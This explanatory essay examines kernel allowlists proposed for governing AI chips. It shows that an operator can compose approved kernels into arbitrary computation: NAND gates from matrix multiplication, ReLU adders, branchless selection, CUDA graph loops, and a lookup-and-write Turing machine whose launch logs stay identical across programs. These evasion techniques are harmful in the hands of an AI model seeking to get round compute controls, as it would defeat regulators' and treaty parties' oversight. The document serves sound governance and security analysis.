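# Composing approved GPU kernels into arbitrary computation, and what it means for kernel allowlists

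## GPU kernels, allowlists and what an allowlist checks

A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or similar AI chip. A kernel allowlist is a list of kernels that some authority has approved, together with a mechanism that blocks all others. Nvidia already ships such a list for one of its embedded processors. AI governance researchers have proposed similar checks so that a regulator or the parties to a treaty could limit what large collections of AI chips can do.

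Kernels are small, and useful work takes many of them in succession. The operator, the party that runs the chips and has to obey the allowlist, decides which approved kernel runs next and on what data. A series of approved kernels can therefore add up to a computation that the authority never reviewed. An allowlist's value as a limit on the operator depends on which computations can be built this way and how much overhead they incur.

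### Kernels and launches

A GPU is fast because it runs a short program, called a kernel, in thousands of copies at once, each working on a different piece of the data. The host, meaning the central processor (CPU) and the software on it, sends the GPU its kernels, data and commands. Each execution of a kernel is called a launch.

Matrix multiplication makes a good example, because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Take a matrix A with m rows and k columns and a matrix B with k rows and n columns. Their product C has m rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is

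c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_ik·b_kj

No entry of C depends on any other entry, so the GPU can work on all of them in parallel. To get this done, the host goes through four steps:

1. It reserves three regions of the GPU's memory, known as buffers, and copies A and B into two of them.
2. It loads the compiled matrix-multiplication kernel.
3. It issues the launch. The command names the kernel, passes its arguments (the addresses of the three buffers and the sizes m, k and n), and sets the launch dimensions, which fix how many copies of the program run and how they divide into groups.
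4. When the GPU has filled the third buffer, the host copies C out, or passes the address of C as an input to the next launch.

The kernel does not determine what A and B contain. If A holds 4,096 × 4,096 parameters of a language model and B holds the model's intermediate values for 512 words of text, the launch performs about 17 billion floating-point operations (2·m·k·n) and completes one small step in running the model. If both input buffers instead hold a table of a transport network, with a 1 wherever a direct link joins two stations and a 0 elsewhere, a bit-for-bit identical kernel counts the two-leg routes between every pair of stations.

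Developers seldom write such launches by hand. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual process. A developer defines a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which turns the model into a graph of operations and spreads it over many GPUs. Kernels written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, express each GPU's share, and Nvidia's proprietary driver converts those kernels into machine instructions. An allowlist that checks kernels in the form the developer supplies therefore depends on the driver, which runs on the host, for everything that happens afterwards.

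### Hashes and signatures

An allowlist identifies a kernel by its hash or by a signature. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string, and changing a single byte of the file gives an entirely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The device can therefore store the hashes of the approved kernels, hash each kernel the host submits, and refuse to load any whose hash is not on the list.

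With signatures, the authority signs the hash of each approved kernel with a private key, and the device holds only the matching public key. The authority can then approve a new kernel without updating the device. Withdrawing an approval is harder, because an old signature stays valid unless the device has a way to reject it, such as an expiry date or a list of revoked signatures.

Several parties can also share the power to approve. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for updating the firmware of a governance device, which hashes the new binary and accepts the update once it finds valid signatures from k different authorised parties. The procedure is not specific to firmware, so the parties to a treaty could approve kernels the same way.

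Both kinds of check match exact bytes, so a kernel needs a new approval whenever a developer recompiles it with another compiler version or tunes it for a different matrix shape. To limit its workload, an authority will probably prefer a short list of general kernels that take sizes and options as arguments over a long list of specialised ones. This is convenient for everyone, but it means that the arguments, which the hash does not cover, determine more of the computation.

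### A shipped example

Nvidia's *VPU Application Signing* documents an allowlist for the Programmable Vision Accelerator, a processor for image work in Nvidia's chips for robots and cars. The allowlist governs which executables can run on the accelerator's vector processing unit (VPU). A script collects the signatures of compiled executables into an allowlist file, and another tool merges the files from different software packages into one list for the whole system. If a user tries to register an executable whose signature is not on the list, the operation fails.

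From driver version 2007 onwards, the check is off by default at boot, and an administrator has to turn it on. An administrator can also turn it off again or replace the list. Nvidia makes changes harder in the production version of its safety-certified car software, where the list is part of the system image and replacing it requires rebuilding the image and writing it to the device again.

These arrangements suit an owner who wants to keep ordinary users and stray software from running unknown code on a machine. A program's presence on the list shows that an administrator allowed it, not that anyone examined it. Nvidia's own build scripts automatically add every executable the developer compiles to an allowlist file. When the list is used for governance, it is meant to restrict the operator, who is also the administrator, so the operator must not have the power to enable, replace or disable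 it.

### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for that purpose. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can access the information and instructions that go in and out. It can sign claims about what the chip has done, and its firmware can block operations that break a set of rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys, and the designers can have it destroy the AI chip as well. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months, for example, and stop the chip if none arrives.

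Petrie and Aarne call a component on the main data path an interlock. In their design, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can watch or control the flow while treating the accelerator as a black box. An interlock has to keep up with the connection it sits on, which is difficult at the speeds of an Nvidia H100: about 3 terabytes per second to its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs) and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the network interface card, which third parties could replace without redesigning the AI chip.

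Putting the guarantee processor on the network card has a drawback for a kernel allowlist, because kernels and launch commands come from the host in the same server, while the card carries traffic between servers. The processor would have to detect launches indirectly, by reading the accelerator's memory or by relying on declarations that it then verifies. An allowlist that blocks kernels before they run needs a checkpoint on the link between the host and the accelerator, or inside the accelerator.

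The 2025 proposal by Petrie and colleagues also contains something close to an allowlist for whole workloads. They suggest a baseline ruleset that would stay in force even if an operator's licence lapsed, under which authorities could permanently sign particular workloads as safe. Their example is running one specific model with specific safeguards, which ties the approval to the model's parameters as well as the code. Common scientific simulations are another candidate. Most chips that serve finished models might then run without any licence. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky because a model's dangers may come to light long after its release, and an authority cannot reliably force operators to install corrections to a baseline meant to be permanent.

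Other papers suggest related ideas in less detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an "allow" or "disallow" list of chip operations among the ways a flexHEG might classify workloads. It also describes a stricter regime in which a regulator approves each workload. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small licence-checking blocks spread across a chip, but leaves licences for approved workloads or specific model weights to future work.

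All of this is some way from deployment. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG designs, as requiring research and development, his category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He adds that the published literature has not addressed how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce its performance. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power draw and does not control what enters the chip.

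### Four ways to check a workload

Once a guarantee processor can see what a chip is doing, it still needs a method for deciding whether the activity complies with the rules. Petrie and Aarne set out four:

- Transparent logging and auditing keeps detailed records of operations, and often snapshots of memory, for people to inspect afterwards.
- Automated scanning leaves the developer's workload as it is and tries to classify it from code, power draw, memory use and communication patterns.
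- Compute graph declaration has the developer state each operation and the data it acts on, and the device verifies these statements and compiles them into a record of which output feeds which input.
- Framework-based verification makes the hardware available only through a limited set of programming interfaces, which either rule out forbidden workloads or make them easy to detect.

In their discussion of compute graph declaration, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could describe their work using a fixed library of checkable operations, each with a description of its input and output formats. They expect the library to be fairly small because accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for instance, mainly support tensor operations, arithmetic and a few transcendental functions.

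A kernel allowlist could use the same library, and it resembles the framework approach in that it blocks everything else. But the two uses of the library give very different assurance. A declared compute graph uses the library's kernels to describe the whole computation, including where each piece of data came from, whereas an allowlist checks only whether each kernel is in the library.

### What the check leaves open

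A successful check shows that the code about to run is byte-for-byte identical to the code the authority approved. If reviewers have studied that code, they know what it does to any input. The check is useful because it keeps out kernels that nobody has examined and stops an operator from quietly modifying an approved one.

The host can still choose what the buffers contain, as the transport network showed, and what arguments to pass. A kernel that takes the sizes m, k and n as arguments will multiply enormous matrices or single numbers, and it will read its inputs from whatever addresses the host supplies, including the address of the previous launch's output.

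The hashes do not record the order or number of kernel launches. Training a large model runs a modest set of kernels an enormous number of times, and a short, harmless experiment may use the same set. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that large training runs and other AI workloads both consist of basic arithmetic.

A kernel allowlist also doesn't check the traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in a distributed job, viewed on its own, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. The traffic between them distinguishes a thousand chips training one model from a thousand chips each doing something small.

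Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in the context of theft. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* drafts requirements for protecting the most valuable AI models against the strongest state hackers. They want accelerators in the most protected zones to verify a signature on all code before running it, including the binaries of individual operations. But they consider signing insufficient, because a compromised host could order small authorised operations so that they carry secret data out, and they write that current implementations lack mechanisms to prevent this. Their concern is narrower than arbitrary computation, since leaking data takes far less than running a forbidden training job. Both problems arise because a host can choose the sequence when a signature covers only the pieces.

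### The threat model

In the governance setting, the adversary is the operator. It controls the host completely, including the drivers and every command they send. It wants to run something the authority meant to exclude, such as training a new model on chips whose allowlist contains only kernels for running finished models. The analysis assumes, in the authority's favor, that the hash check works, the enclosure holds, the signing keys are safe, and the host cannot bypass the check. That last condition is not trivial, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a malicious CPU that sends unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip among the attacks a verifier must address. Even under these assumptions, the operator chooses the data, the arguments, and the order and number of launches, and it can read results back and calculate on the CPU between launches.

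Petrie and Aarne sort adversaries by resources and by whether they need to hide. A company under domestic regulation would have to keep any evasion secret and could trust only a few employees with it. A state that cheats on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists, and one that openly abandons the treaty might assign thousands. One route of attack they list is gaps in the guarantee logic itself, and composing approved kernels falls into this category. It needs no physical tampering, so inspectors would find no broken seals. An operator can also write the software once and copy it to every chip it has, whereas opening enclosures takes effort for each device.

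Petrie and Aarne want circumvention not to be worthwhile for most actors, and do not require absolute security. By that standard, the speed of composed computation matters as much as whether it is possible. The operator already has a general-purpose computer, the host's CPU, which no kernel allowlist restricts. The allowlist limits what can run at the accelerator's speed, so an operator who can get the forbidden result only at CPU speed gains nothing from the accelerator.

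### Functional completeness and Turing-completeness

A set of operations is functionally complete if combinations of them can produce every Boolean function, meaning every rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each possible pattern of finitely many input bits. NAND ("not and") is functionally complete on its own. It outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, so in arithmetic it is 1 − ab. NAND(a, a) gives NOT a, applying NOT to NAND(a, b) gives a AND b, and NAND(NOT a, NOT b) gives a OR b. These three operations are enough to build a circuit for any table of inputs and outputs. For each row whose output is 1, use NOT and AND to build a circuit that outputs 1 only for that row's inputs, then join the results with OR. AND and OR without NOT are not functionally complete, because changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output of a circuit built from them from 1 to 0, as NOT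 requires.

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any algorithm, given unlimited time and memory. This requires more than functional completeness, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs and finishes after a fixed number of steps, whereas an algorithm such as long division accepts numbers of any length and repeats a step until some condition holds. A Turing-complete system therefore needs memory that can grow and a way for earlier results to decide what happens next. No physical computer has unlimited memory, so in practice people call a machine Turing-complete if that is all it lacks. On a GPU under an allowlist, the host can repeat launches and choose each one based on earlier results, so the kernels only need to supply the logic and the storage.

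## How a sequence of approved kernels becomes a program

### The allowlist as an instruction set

A processor's instruction set is the fixed list of operations its circuits can perform, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one memory location to another. A program is a series of these instructions, each with its operands (the values or addresses it works on). The processor's control unit fetches the instructions one at a time. Some instructions create loops and branches by making the control unit go back or skip ahead when a result is zero or negative.

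A GPU under a kernel allowlist works in much the same way. The approved kernels are the instruction set, and a launch is one instruction. A launch's operands are the buffer addresses and sizes that the host passes with it, and GPU memory holds the intermediate results. The host acts as the control unit, since it can issue launches in any order and repeat or skip any of them.

An authority that approves kernels one by one is therefore reviewing an instruction set. Reviewing a laptop's add and copy instructions doesn't reveal what software the laptop will run. Reviewing kernels can reveal more only if the approved kernels are too weak to combine into much else, and even a very small instruction set can support every program. The standard example is a computer whose only instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". The instruction takes three addresses,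 a, b and c. It subtracts the value at a from the value at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program continues from c. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction.

*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simple neural network with 23 layers can carry out SUBLEQ. The network works as a general-purpose computer if its output is repeatedly fed back in as its input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds constants and replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations are among the most common in AI, so an allowlist for AI work is likely to include kernels that can perform them.

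A CPU instruction handles a few numbers, while a single kernel launch may handle billions and takes much longer to start. This affects how fast a composed program runs but not what it can compute.

### NAND from one matrix multiplication

Suppose the allowlist contains a single kernel, a general matrix multiplication, and the operator chooses what goes into its two input matrices. Let a and b be bits. The host sets the sizes to m = 1, k = 2 and n = 1, writes the row (1, a) into the first buffer, and writes the column (1, −b) into the second. The kernel multiplies matching entries and adds the products:

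1·1 + a·(−b) = 1 − ab

This is NAND, which is functionally complete, so this one kernel can compute every Boolean function if the operator launches it often enough.

To chain the launches, the operator has to put each output into the form that the next launch expects. The kernel writes a single number d, which is 0 or 1, but a NAND takes its inputs as pairs, (1, d) on the left or (1, −d) on the right. The host can produce the left-hand pair without an extra launch. It reserves a two-cell buffer, puts a 1 in the first cell, and gives the kernel the address of the second cell for its output. For the right-hand pair, the host adds a launch with m = k = n = 1, which multiplies d by −1 and writes the result in the cell after another 1. A row and a column of two numbers have the same layout in memory, so the host can use a buffer as either by changing the sizes it passes.

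All the numbers involved are 1, 0 or −1, which every number format used in AI can represent exactly. Each NAND outputs exactly 0 or 1, so rounding errors don't accumulate however long the chain gets.

This construction is wasteful. The usual circuit for adding two bits and a carry takes nine NANDs, so adding two 8-bit numbers takes 72, not counting launches that only change a sign. Running many NANDs in parallel is also awkward, because both matrices hold data. If the operator multiplies a stack of a thousand rows (1, a) by a thousand columns (1, −b), the kernel combines every row with every column, and only a thousand of the million results are useful. A kernel that multiplies many separate small matrices in one launch would avoid the unused results, as would a second operation that lets the data stay in one matrix.

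### Adding two 8-bit numbers

That second operation can be ReLU (rectified linear unit), which developers often place between the layers of a neural network. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(−2) = 0 and ReLU(3) = 3.

Binary addition works like addition on paper. Starting from the right, one adds the two digits in each position and the carry from the previous position, writes down one digit, and carries the other. Let a and b be the two bits in a position and c the incoming carry, and let t = a + b + c. Then let

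r1 = ReLU(t − 1) and r2 = ReLU(t − 2).

The new carry is r1 − r2, and the sum bit is t − 2r1 + 2r2. The total t can take only four values, so it is easy to check them all:

| t | r1 | r2 | new carry (r1 − r2) | sum bit (t − 2r1 + 2r2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, twice the carry plus the sum bit equals t, as it should.

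Each position takes three launches:

1. A multiplication turns the column (1, a, b, c) into (t, t − 1, t − 2). The matrix that does this has the rows (0, 1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, 1, 1).
2. A ReLU launch turns that column into (t, r1, r2). The total t is never negative, so it passes through unchanged.
3. Another multiplication, by a matrix with the rows (0, 1, −1) and (1, −2, 2), produces the new carry and the sum bit.

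Eight positions take 24 launches. The last multiplication for one position comes directly before the first multiplication for the next, so the operator can replace the two with a single multiplication by the product of their matrices, computed beforehand. The merged step calculates the next total as a′ + b′ + r1 − r2, where a′ and b′ are the next two input bits. That leaves nine multiplications and the eight ReLU launches between them, or 17 launches in total.

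Each column must hold everything that later steps need, including the input bits of positions not yet reached, the finished sum bits and the constant 1. None of these is negative, so the ReLU launches don't change them. The first column holds 17 numbers (the constant and sixteen input bits, with no carry yet), and the last holds the eight sum bits and the final carry.

In this version the data stays in one matrix and the other holds only constants. Each column of the output depends only on the matching column of the input, so the operator can add a million pairs of numbers with the same 17 launches by putting each pair in its own column. The constants act as the program, since different constants with the same two kernels would produce a different calculation.

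Multiplying the row (1, 1) by the column (x, y) gives x + y directly, so addition alone doesn't require the 17-launch adder. The adder shows that two ordinary kernels can do exact work on individual bits, which is what hash functions and ciphers consist of. The operator can also do the logic more efficiently by calculating thousands of NANDs in a batch, since a AND b is ReLU(a + b − 1) and NAND is 1 minus that.

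Liang and colleagues' network takes six layers to add one-bit numbers and repeats those layers 2d times for d-bit numbers. That comes to 96 layers for 8 bits, while the method above does the same job in eight ReLU steps. Part of the gap probably comes from storing bits as −1 and 1, which makes it easy to look up addresses but means that a ReLU would set every −1 to 0 unless the network shifts the values first. They also wanted one fixed network that could run any program, and they acknowledge that theirs may not be the smallest.

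### Choosing between two results without a jump

Programs often have to use x if a condition holds and y otherwise. A CPU usually does this by jumping past the instructions it doesn't need. A fixed sequence of kernel launches has no jumps, but it can compute both x and y and then keep the one the condition selects.

Let c be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be a number that neither x nor y can exceed, with both at least 0. The selected value is

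ReLU(x − M(1 − c)) + ReLU(y − Mc).

If c = 1, the first term is ReLU(x), which is x, and the second is ReLU(y − M), which is 0 because y is at most M. If c = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is y. For bytes, M is 255, so with x = 40, y = 200 and c = 0, the first term is ReLU(−215) = 0 and the second is ReLU(200) = 200, which gives y.

The expressions inside the two ReLUs are sums of x, y, c and a constant, each times a fixed number, so one matrix multiplication produces both. A ReLU launch and a second multiplication then complete the computation. As in the adder, the multiplications can merge with adjacent ones. 32-bit floating point represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so whole-number inputs give exact results as long as the sums stay within that range.

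The condition can also come from the data. For whole numbers x and y, ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − y − 1) is 1 if x is greater than y and 0 otherwise. This is the same difference of two ReLUs that computed the carry.

Table lookups work similarly. To read the fifth entry of a table, the operator multiplies the table by a row with a 1 in the fifth position and zeros elsewhere. If the program calculates the position, the operator can build that row from the position's bits with the AND formula. This lets the program read from memory at addresses that depend on its data, even though the host passes the same buffer addresses every time.

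The drawback is that the GPU calculates both sides of every choice. The work adds up when choices follow one another but multiplies when they are nested, so ten levels of "if" inside "if" can have 1,024 outcomes, each needing its own calculation. The list of launches also looks the same whichever way the choices go, which is useful to the operator.

### Unrolled programs

Many loops run a number of times that is known in advance. For example, the adder loops over eight bit positions, so the host issues the same kinds of launches eight times. The result is an unrolled program, a series of launches whose loops and branches the host has already resolved. The series can be long, but the GPU's results don't affect which launches the host issues.

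Any calculation on inputs of a fixed size, with a known limit on its number of steps, can become a fixed series of launches. Neural network training mostly fits this description because the developer chooses the number of layers, the batch size and the number of training steps before the run begins. An operator who wants to train a model with kernels approved for another purpose could write out most of the run's launches in advance.

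Petrie and Aarne make a related distinction between static declarations of a compute graph, in which a developer declares the whole computation before it starts, and dynamic ones, in which the developer declares each operation as it happens. Static declarations suit workloads whose order of operations doesn't depend on the data, such as running an ordinary dense neural network for a fixed number of steps. They cannot describe a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses a few of its sub-networks for each piece of text as it runs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a programming framework could require static declarations, which would rule out loops whose length depends on the data.

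Such a rule would give reviewers the complete list of launches in advance and rule out convenient ways of writing many programs. It would still allow unrolled programs, because an operator can replace a data-dependent choice with the selection formula and a data-dependent loop with a fixed number of passes.

In *CUDA Graphs Conditional Nodes*, slides from a talk, Nvidia engineer Jones (2024) describes "iterate until converged" as an almost universal pattern. His example is the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large systems of linear equations. Each pass improves the answer, and the loop stops when the remaining error falls to a hundred-millionth or less. An unrolled version has to fix the number of passes, say at 1,000, and use the selection formula after each pass to keep the old answer once the error is small enough. If a typical problem needs 50 passes, the other 950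 are wasted, while a problem that needs 1,200 ends without a good enough answer. A search that may run for any length of time has no safe limit, so a fixed series of launches cannot replace it.

### Loops that the host controls

The host can avoid the limit by checking the results after each pass. It copies the remaining error from GPU memory, compares it with the target, and either launches another pass or stops. This is an ordinary CPU loop whose body runs on the GPU. The host can branch the same way, by reading one number and using it to select the next kernel.

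Developers often write programs like this. When a language model generates text, the host software typically checks each new token and stops when the model produces its end marker. The *CUDA Graphs* chapter of Nvidia's programming guide gives a more general example. A loop on the host launches one group of kernels that produces data and another that uses it, then launches a third group only if a CPU function has set a flag.

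An allowlist that checks only kernels can't prevent this, because the host needs no special kernel, only the ability to read results, and the chip would be useless to its operator without that. With loops of this kind, a functionally complete set of kernels becomes Turing-complete in practice. When the GPU's memory is full, the host can move data to its own memory or to disk, so storage is limited by the operator's whole system rather than by one chip.

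The program loses time whenever the host stops to read a result. According to Nvidia's *Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Conditional Nodes*, returning control to the CPU keeps the CPU busy, adds overhead with each new launch, and gives Nvidia's software fewer chances to optimise the work as a whole. The operator can reduce this overhead by checking less often. If the host reads the error after every tenth pass, it stops a tenth as often, and the program runs at most nine unnecessary passes at the end.

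The operator can also leave the decisions to the CPU while the GPU does the bulk arithmetic. This suits programs that make few decisions and do a lot of calculation between them. Programs that must decide separately for each piece of data gain more from the selection formula.

### Loops and branches on the GPU itself

On current Nvidia GPUs, the host doesn't have to make every decision. A CUDA graph describes a group of operations, such as launches and copies, and the dependencies between them. The host builds the graph once and can then run all of it with one command, any number of times. Between runs, it can change the arguments of individual launches or switch some of them off.

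Nvidia added conditional nodes to these graphs in version 12.4 of the CUDA toolkit. An IF node contains a smaller graph that runs only if a value called the condition is not zero. A WHILE node runs its inner graph repeatedly until the condition is zero. Version 12.8 added an optional second graph to the IF node, for the "else" case, and a SWITCH node, which holds several graphs and runs the one whose index equals the condition. According to Nvidia's *cudaConditionalNodeParams Struct Reference*, a SWITCH node can hold any number of graphs and runs none of them if the condition has no match. Conditional nodes can be nested. The toolkit has since reached version 13.4 (*CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*), and the programming guide documents all three types of node.

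The GPU evaluates the condition when the preceding work finishes, without involving the CPU. The host can give the condition a starting value, but only a kernel can make it depend on what the GPU calculates during the run, by calling a function that Nvidia provides. The operator can therefore use data-dependent loops on the GPU only if the allowlist contains a kernel that sets conditions.

Such a kernel can be tiny. Warp, a Python library for GPU programming, offers a branching command that reads its condition from the first element of an array. A kernel can do the same inside a graph by copying one number from memory into the condition. A reviewer looking at that kernel alone would find nothing wrong with it, but it lets the output of any earlier launch decide a branch. Petrie and Aarne's idea of ruling out data-dependent loops would mean keeping every such kernel off the allowlist. The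 operator would then have to use unrolled programs and loops on the host, which are slower for some purposes but equally general.

Running kernels can also start graphs, which Nvidia calls device graph launch. A graph can queue itself to run again when it finishes, and Nvidia gives an example that relaunches itself a hundred times. According to Nvidia's *Enabling Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Device Graph Launch*, starting a graph this way takes less than half as long as starting it from the host. Here too a kernel has to contain the call that starts the graph, so an authority can find such kernels by reading their code.

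When control flow runs on the GPU, a checkpoint between the host and the accelerator can't observe how many times the kernels run. The kernels still have to pass the hash check when the host loads them. But the host sends a single command to start a graph, and a WHILE node inside it may then run its kernels ten times or ten million times. Any rule about the number of launches would have to account for this. Everything inside a conditional node has to run on a single GPU, which helps the authority because a loop that coordinates a thousand chips in a training run still needs the hosts.

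An operator can also put a SWITCH node inside a WHILE node, with one approved kernel in each of the SWITCH node's inner graphs. On each pass, a small kernel reads a number from memory and sets the condition, and the SWITCH node runs the kernel with that number. The host normally fixes each kernel's buffer addresses when it builds the graph, so other steps must first copy the right data into those buffers. The GPU then does the control unit's work, using a list of numbers in its memory to select the next approved kernel.

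## Kernels that run programs supplied as data

When a list of numbers drives a SWITCH node inside a WHILE node, the list is a program and the graph is an interpreter, meaning a program that reads another program as data and runs it. An operator with an interpreter can run a different computation by changing the contents of the buffers, without a new launch sequence.

### The universal machine

Alan Turing worked out the idea in 1936, in *On Computable Numbers*. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that rests on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules determines which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next.

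Each task needs its own table, but Turing also described a universal machine that can imitate any other machine. It reads the other machine's table from its tape and follows it step by step, while its own table never changes.

The Python program on a laptop is an interpreter in the same sense. Its file is byte-for-byte identical whether it is sorting a list of names or playing chess, so approving the file by its hash approves every program written in Python.

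### A Turing machine made of lookups and writes

Two ordinary kernels are enough to run any Turing machine. The first is a lookup, which reads a row number from one buffer and copies that row of a table into another buffer. Language models begin with a lookup that fetches a list of numbers for each word of the input. The second is a write, which stores a value at a position read from a buffer. Software that runs language models can use this to add new entries to a cache of earlier results. An allowlist for running trained models would probably contain both kernels.

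A good test case is the two-state busy beaver. Of all the two-state, two-symbol Turing machines that halt when started on a blank tape, it leaves the most ones. Its rules in the usual shorthand are A0:1RB, A1:1LB, B0:1LA and B1:1RH, where A0:1RB means "in state A, reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state B" and H means halt.

To store the rules as numbers, let states A, B and H be 0, 1 and 2, and let the moves left, right and stay be 0, 1 and 2. Each rule becomes three numbers: the symbol to write, the move and the next state. State H gets two rules that write back the current symbol and stay in place, so a halted machine changes nothing.

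| State | Rule on reading 0 | Rule on reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| H | (0, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |

The operator also needs a table of neighbours. Its row for cell h contains h − 1, h + 1 and h, the cells that the head reaches by moving left, moving right and staying. One step of the machine then takes six launches:

1. A lookup in the tape at the head's position h fetches the symbol s.
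2. A lookup in the rule table fetches the row for the current state, which holds two rules.
3. A lookup in that row fetches the rule for s. The third number of the rule, the next state, lands in the cell from which launch 2 reads the current state.
4. A write stores the rule's first number on the tape at position h.
5. A lookup in the table of neighbours fetches the row for h.
6. A lookup in that row, at the position given by the rule's second number, fetches the new h.

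The launches do no arithmetic at all. On a tape of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, with the head starting at cell 4, the machine runs like this:

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Rule | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 00001000 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 00001100 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 00001100 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 00011100 |
| 5 | A | 2 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 00111100 |
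| 6 | B | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 00111100 |

After six steps and 36 launches, the machine is in state H with four ones on the tape.

Suppose the operator replaces the two rules for state A with (1, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0), and puts a binary number on the tape with the head on its last digit. The machine turns ones into zeros as it moves left, changes the first 0 it meets into a 1, and halts. This adds 1 to the number, so 1011 becomes 1100. Only the buffer contents differ from the previous run. The host issues the same launches in the same order, with the same addresses and sizes, so complete logs of the two runs would be identical.

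This holds for any machine whose table fits in the buffer. The operator can reserve room for a thousand states and leave most of it unused. The host can issue a fixed number of steps, since extra steps do no harm, or read the state periodically and stop once it is H. If the head nears the end of the tape, the host can copy the tape into a larger buffer. The six launches therefore act as a universal Turing machine, yet a reviewer who read every line of both kernels would find only a table lookup and a memory write.

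### Neural networks as interpreters

Neural networks can also work as interpreters, using kernels that every AI allowlist has to include. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed construction of such an interpreter using a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

The main operation in a transformer is attention, which can act as a lookup. The network's input is a matrix with one column for each word or item. Each column produces a query, a key and a value, and the layer scores every query against every key. A function called softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the query's column receives the weighted average of the columns' values. If one score is far above the rest, its weight is almost 1, so the column in effect copies the value from a single column, and the data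 determines which one.

Giannou and colleagues divide the input matrix into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of commands. They set the transformer's weights by hand so that one pass through the network fetches the next command, carries it out and updates the memory. The output becomes the next input. The weights never change, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the program.

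Nine layers are enough for SUBLEQ, the subtract-and-branch instruction. With 13 layers, the network can run programs that invert matrices or train a small neural network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. The training result matters for an allowlist meant to permit running finished models but exclude training. The chip would perform only forward passes, the operation used to run a finished model, but those passes would train the small network held in the input matrix.

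These are proofs on paper, and they depend on weights that nobody would get by training. Giannou and colleagues warn that their design has nothing in common with how developers train real language models. Their network takes vectors as input instead of words, and it approximates general mathematical functions with an accuracy that depends on the network's size.

The 23-layer network by Liang and colleagues, also a theoretical result, uses no attention. Its state is one long vector containing the registers, instructions and data, and each pass executes one SUBLEQ instruction. For a vector of length n, the number of operations per pass is proportional to n log n, compared with n² for the looped transformer. The memory is finite and fairly small. By their formula, a vector of 1,024 entries with room for 20 instructions leaves 382 one-bit memory cells.

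In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) built an eight-layer transformer with 4.7 million parameters that runs programs compiled from the C programming language. It turns all 22 of its instructions into subtractions, so it doesn't need a separate circuit for each. To add two numbers, it subtracts the negative of one from the other, and to copy a number, it subtracts zero. The program occupies up to 928 columns of the input matrix, and each pass executes one instruction. The same weights ran a playable game of Snake and a simple 3D shooting game, while a smaller version with more memory cells solved Sudoku puzzles.

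Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests and matched a conventional interpreter on every program he tried. The standard version has only 8-bit numbers and 64 memory cells. It is also slow, taking about 10 milliseconds per instruction on an Nvidia RTX 4080, so a single move in Snake, at roughly 84 instructions, takes most of a second. Any column in Loom can read any other, whereas each word in an ordinary language model can draw only on earlier words, and a kernel check could catch this difference. An approved attention kernel limited to earlier words wouldn't run Loom, but separate kernels for matrix multiplication and softmax would.

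### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

Percepta, an AI company that the investor General Catalyst launched in 2025, has a design that keeps the restriction. Percepta announced it in its *Field Notes* in March 2026 as a computer inside a transformer that can run arbitrary C programs. Tzamos (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that the weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C and many other languages can be compiled to.

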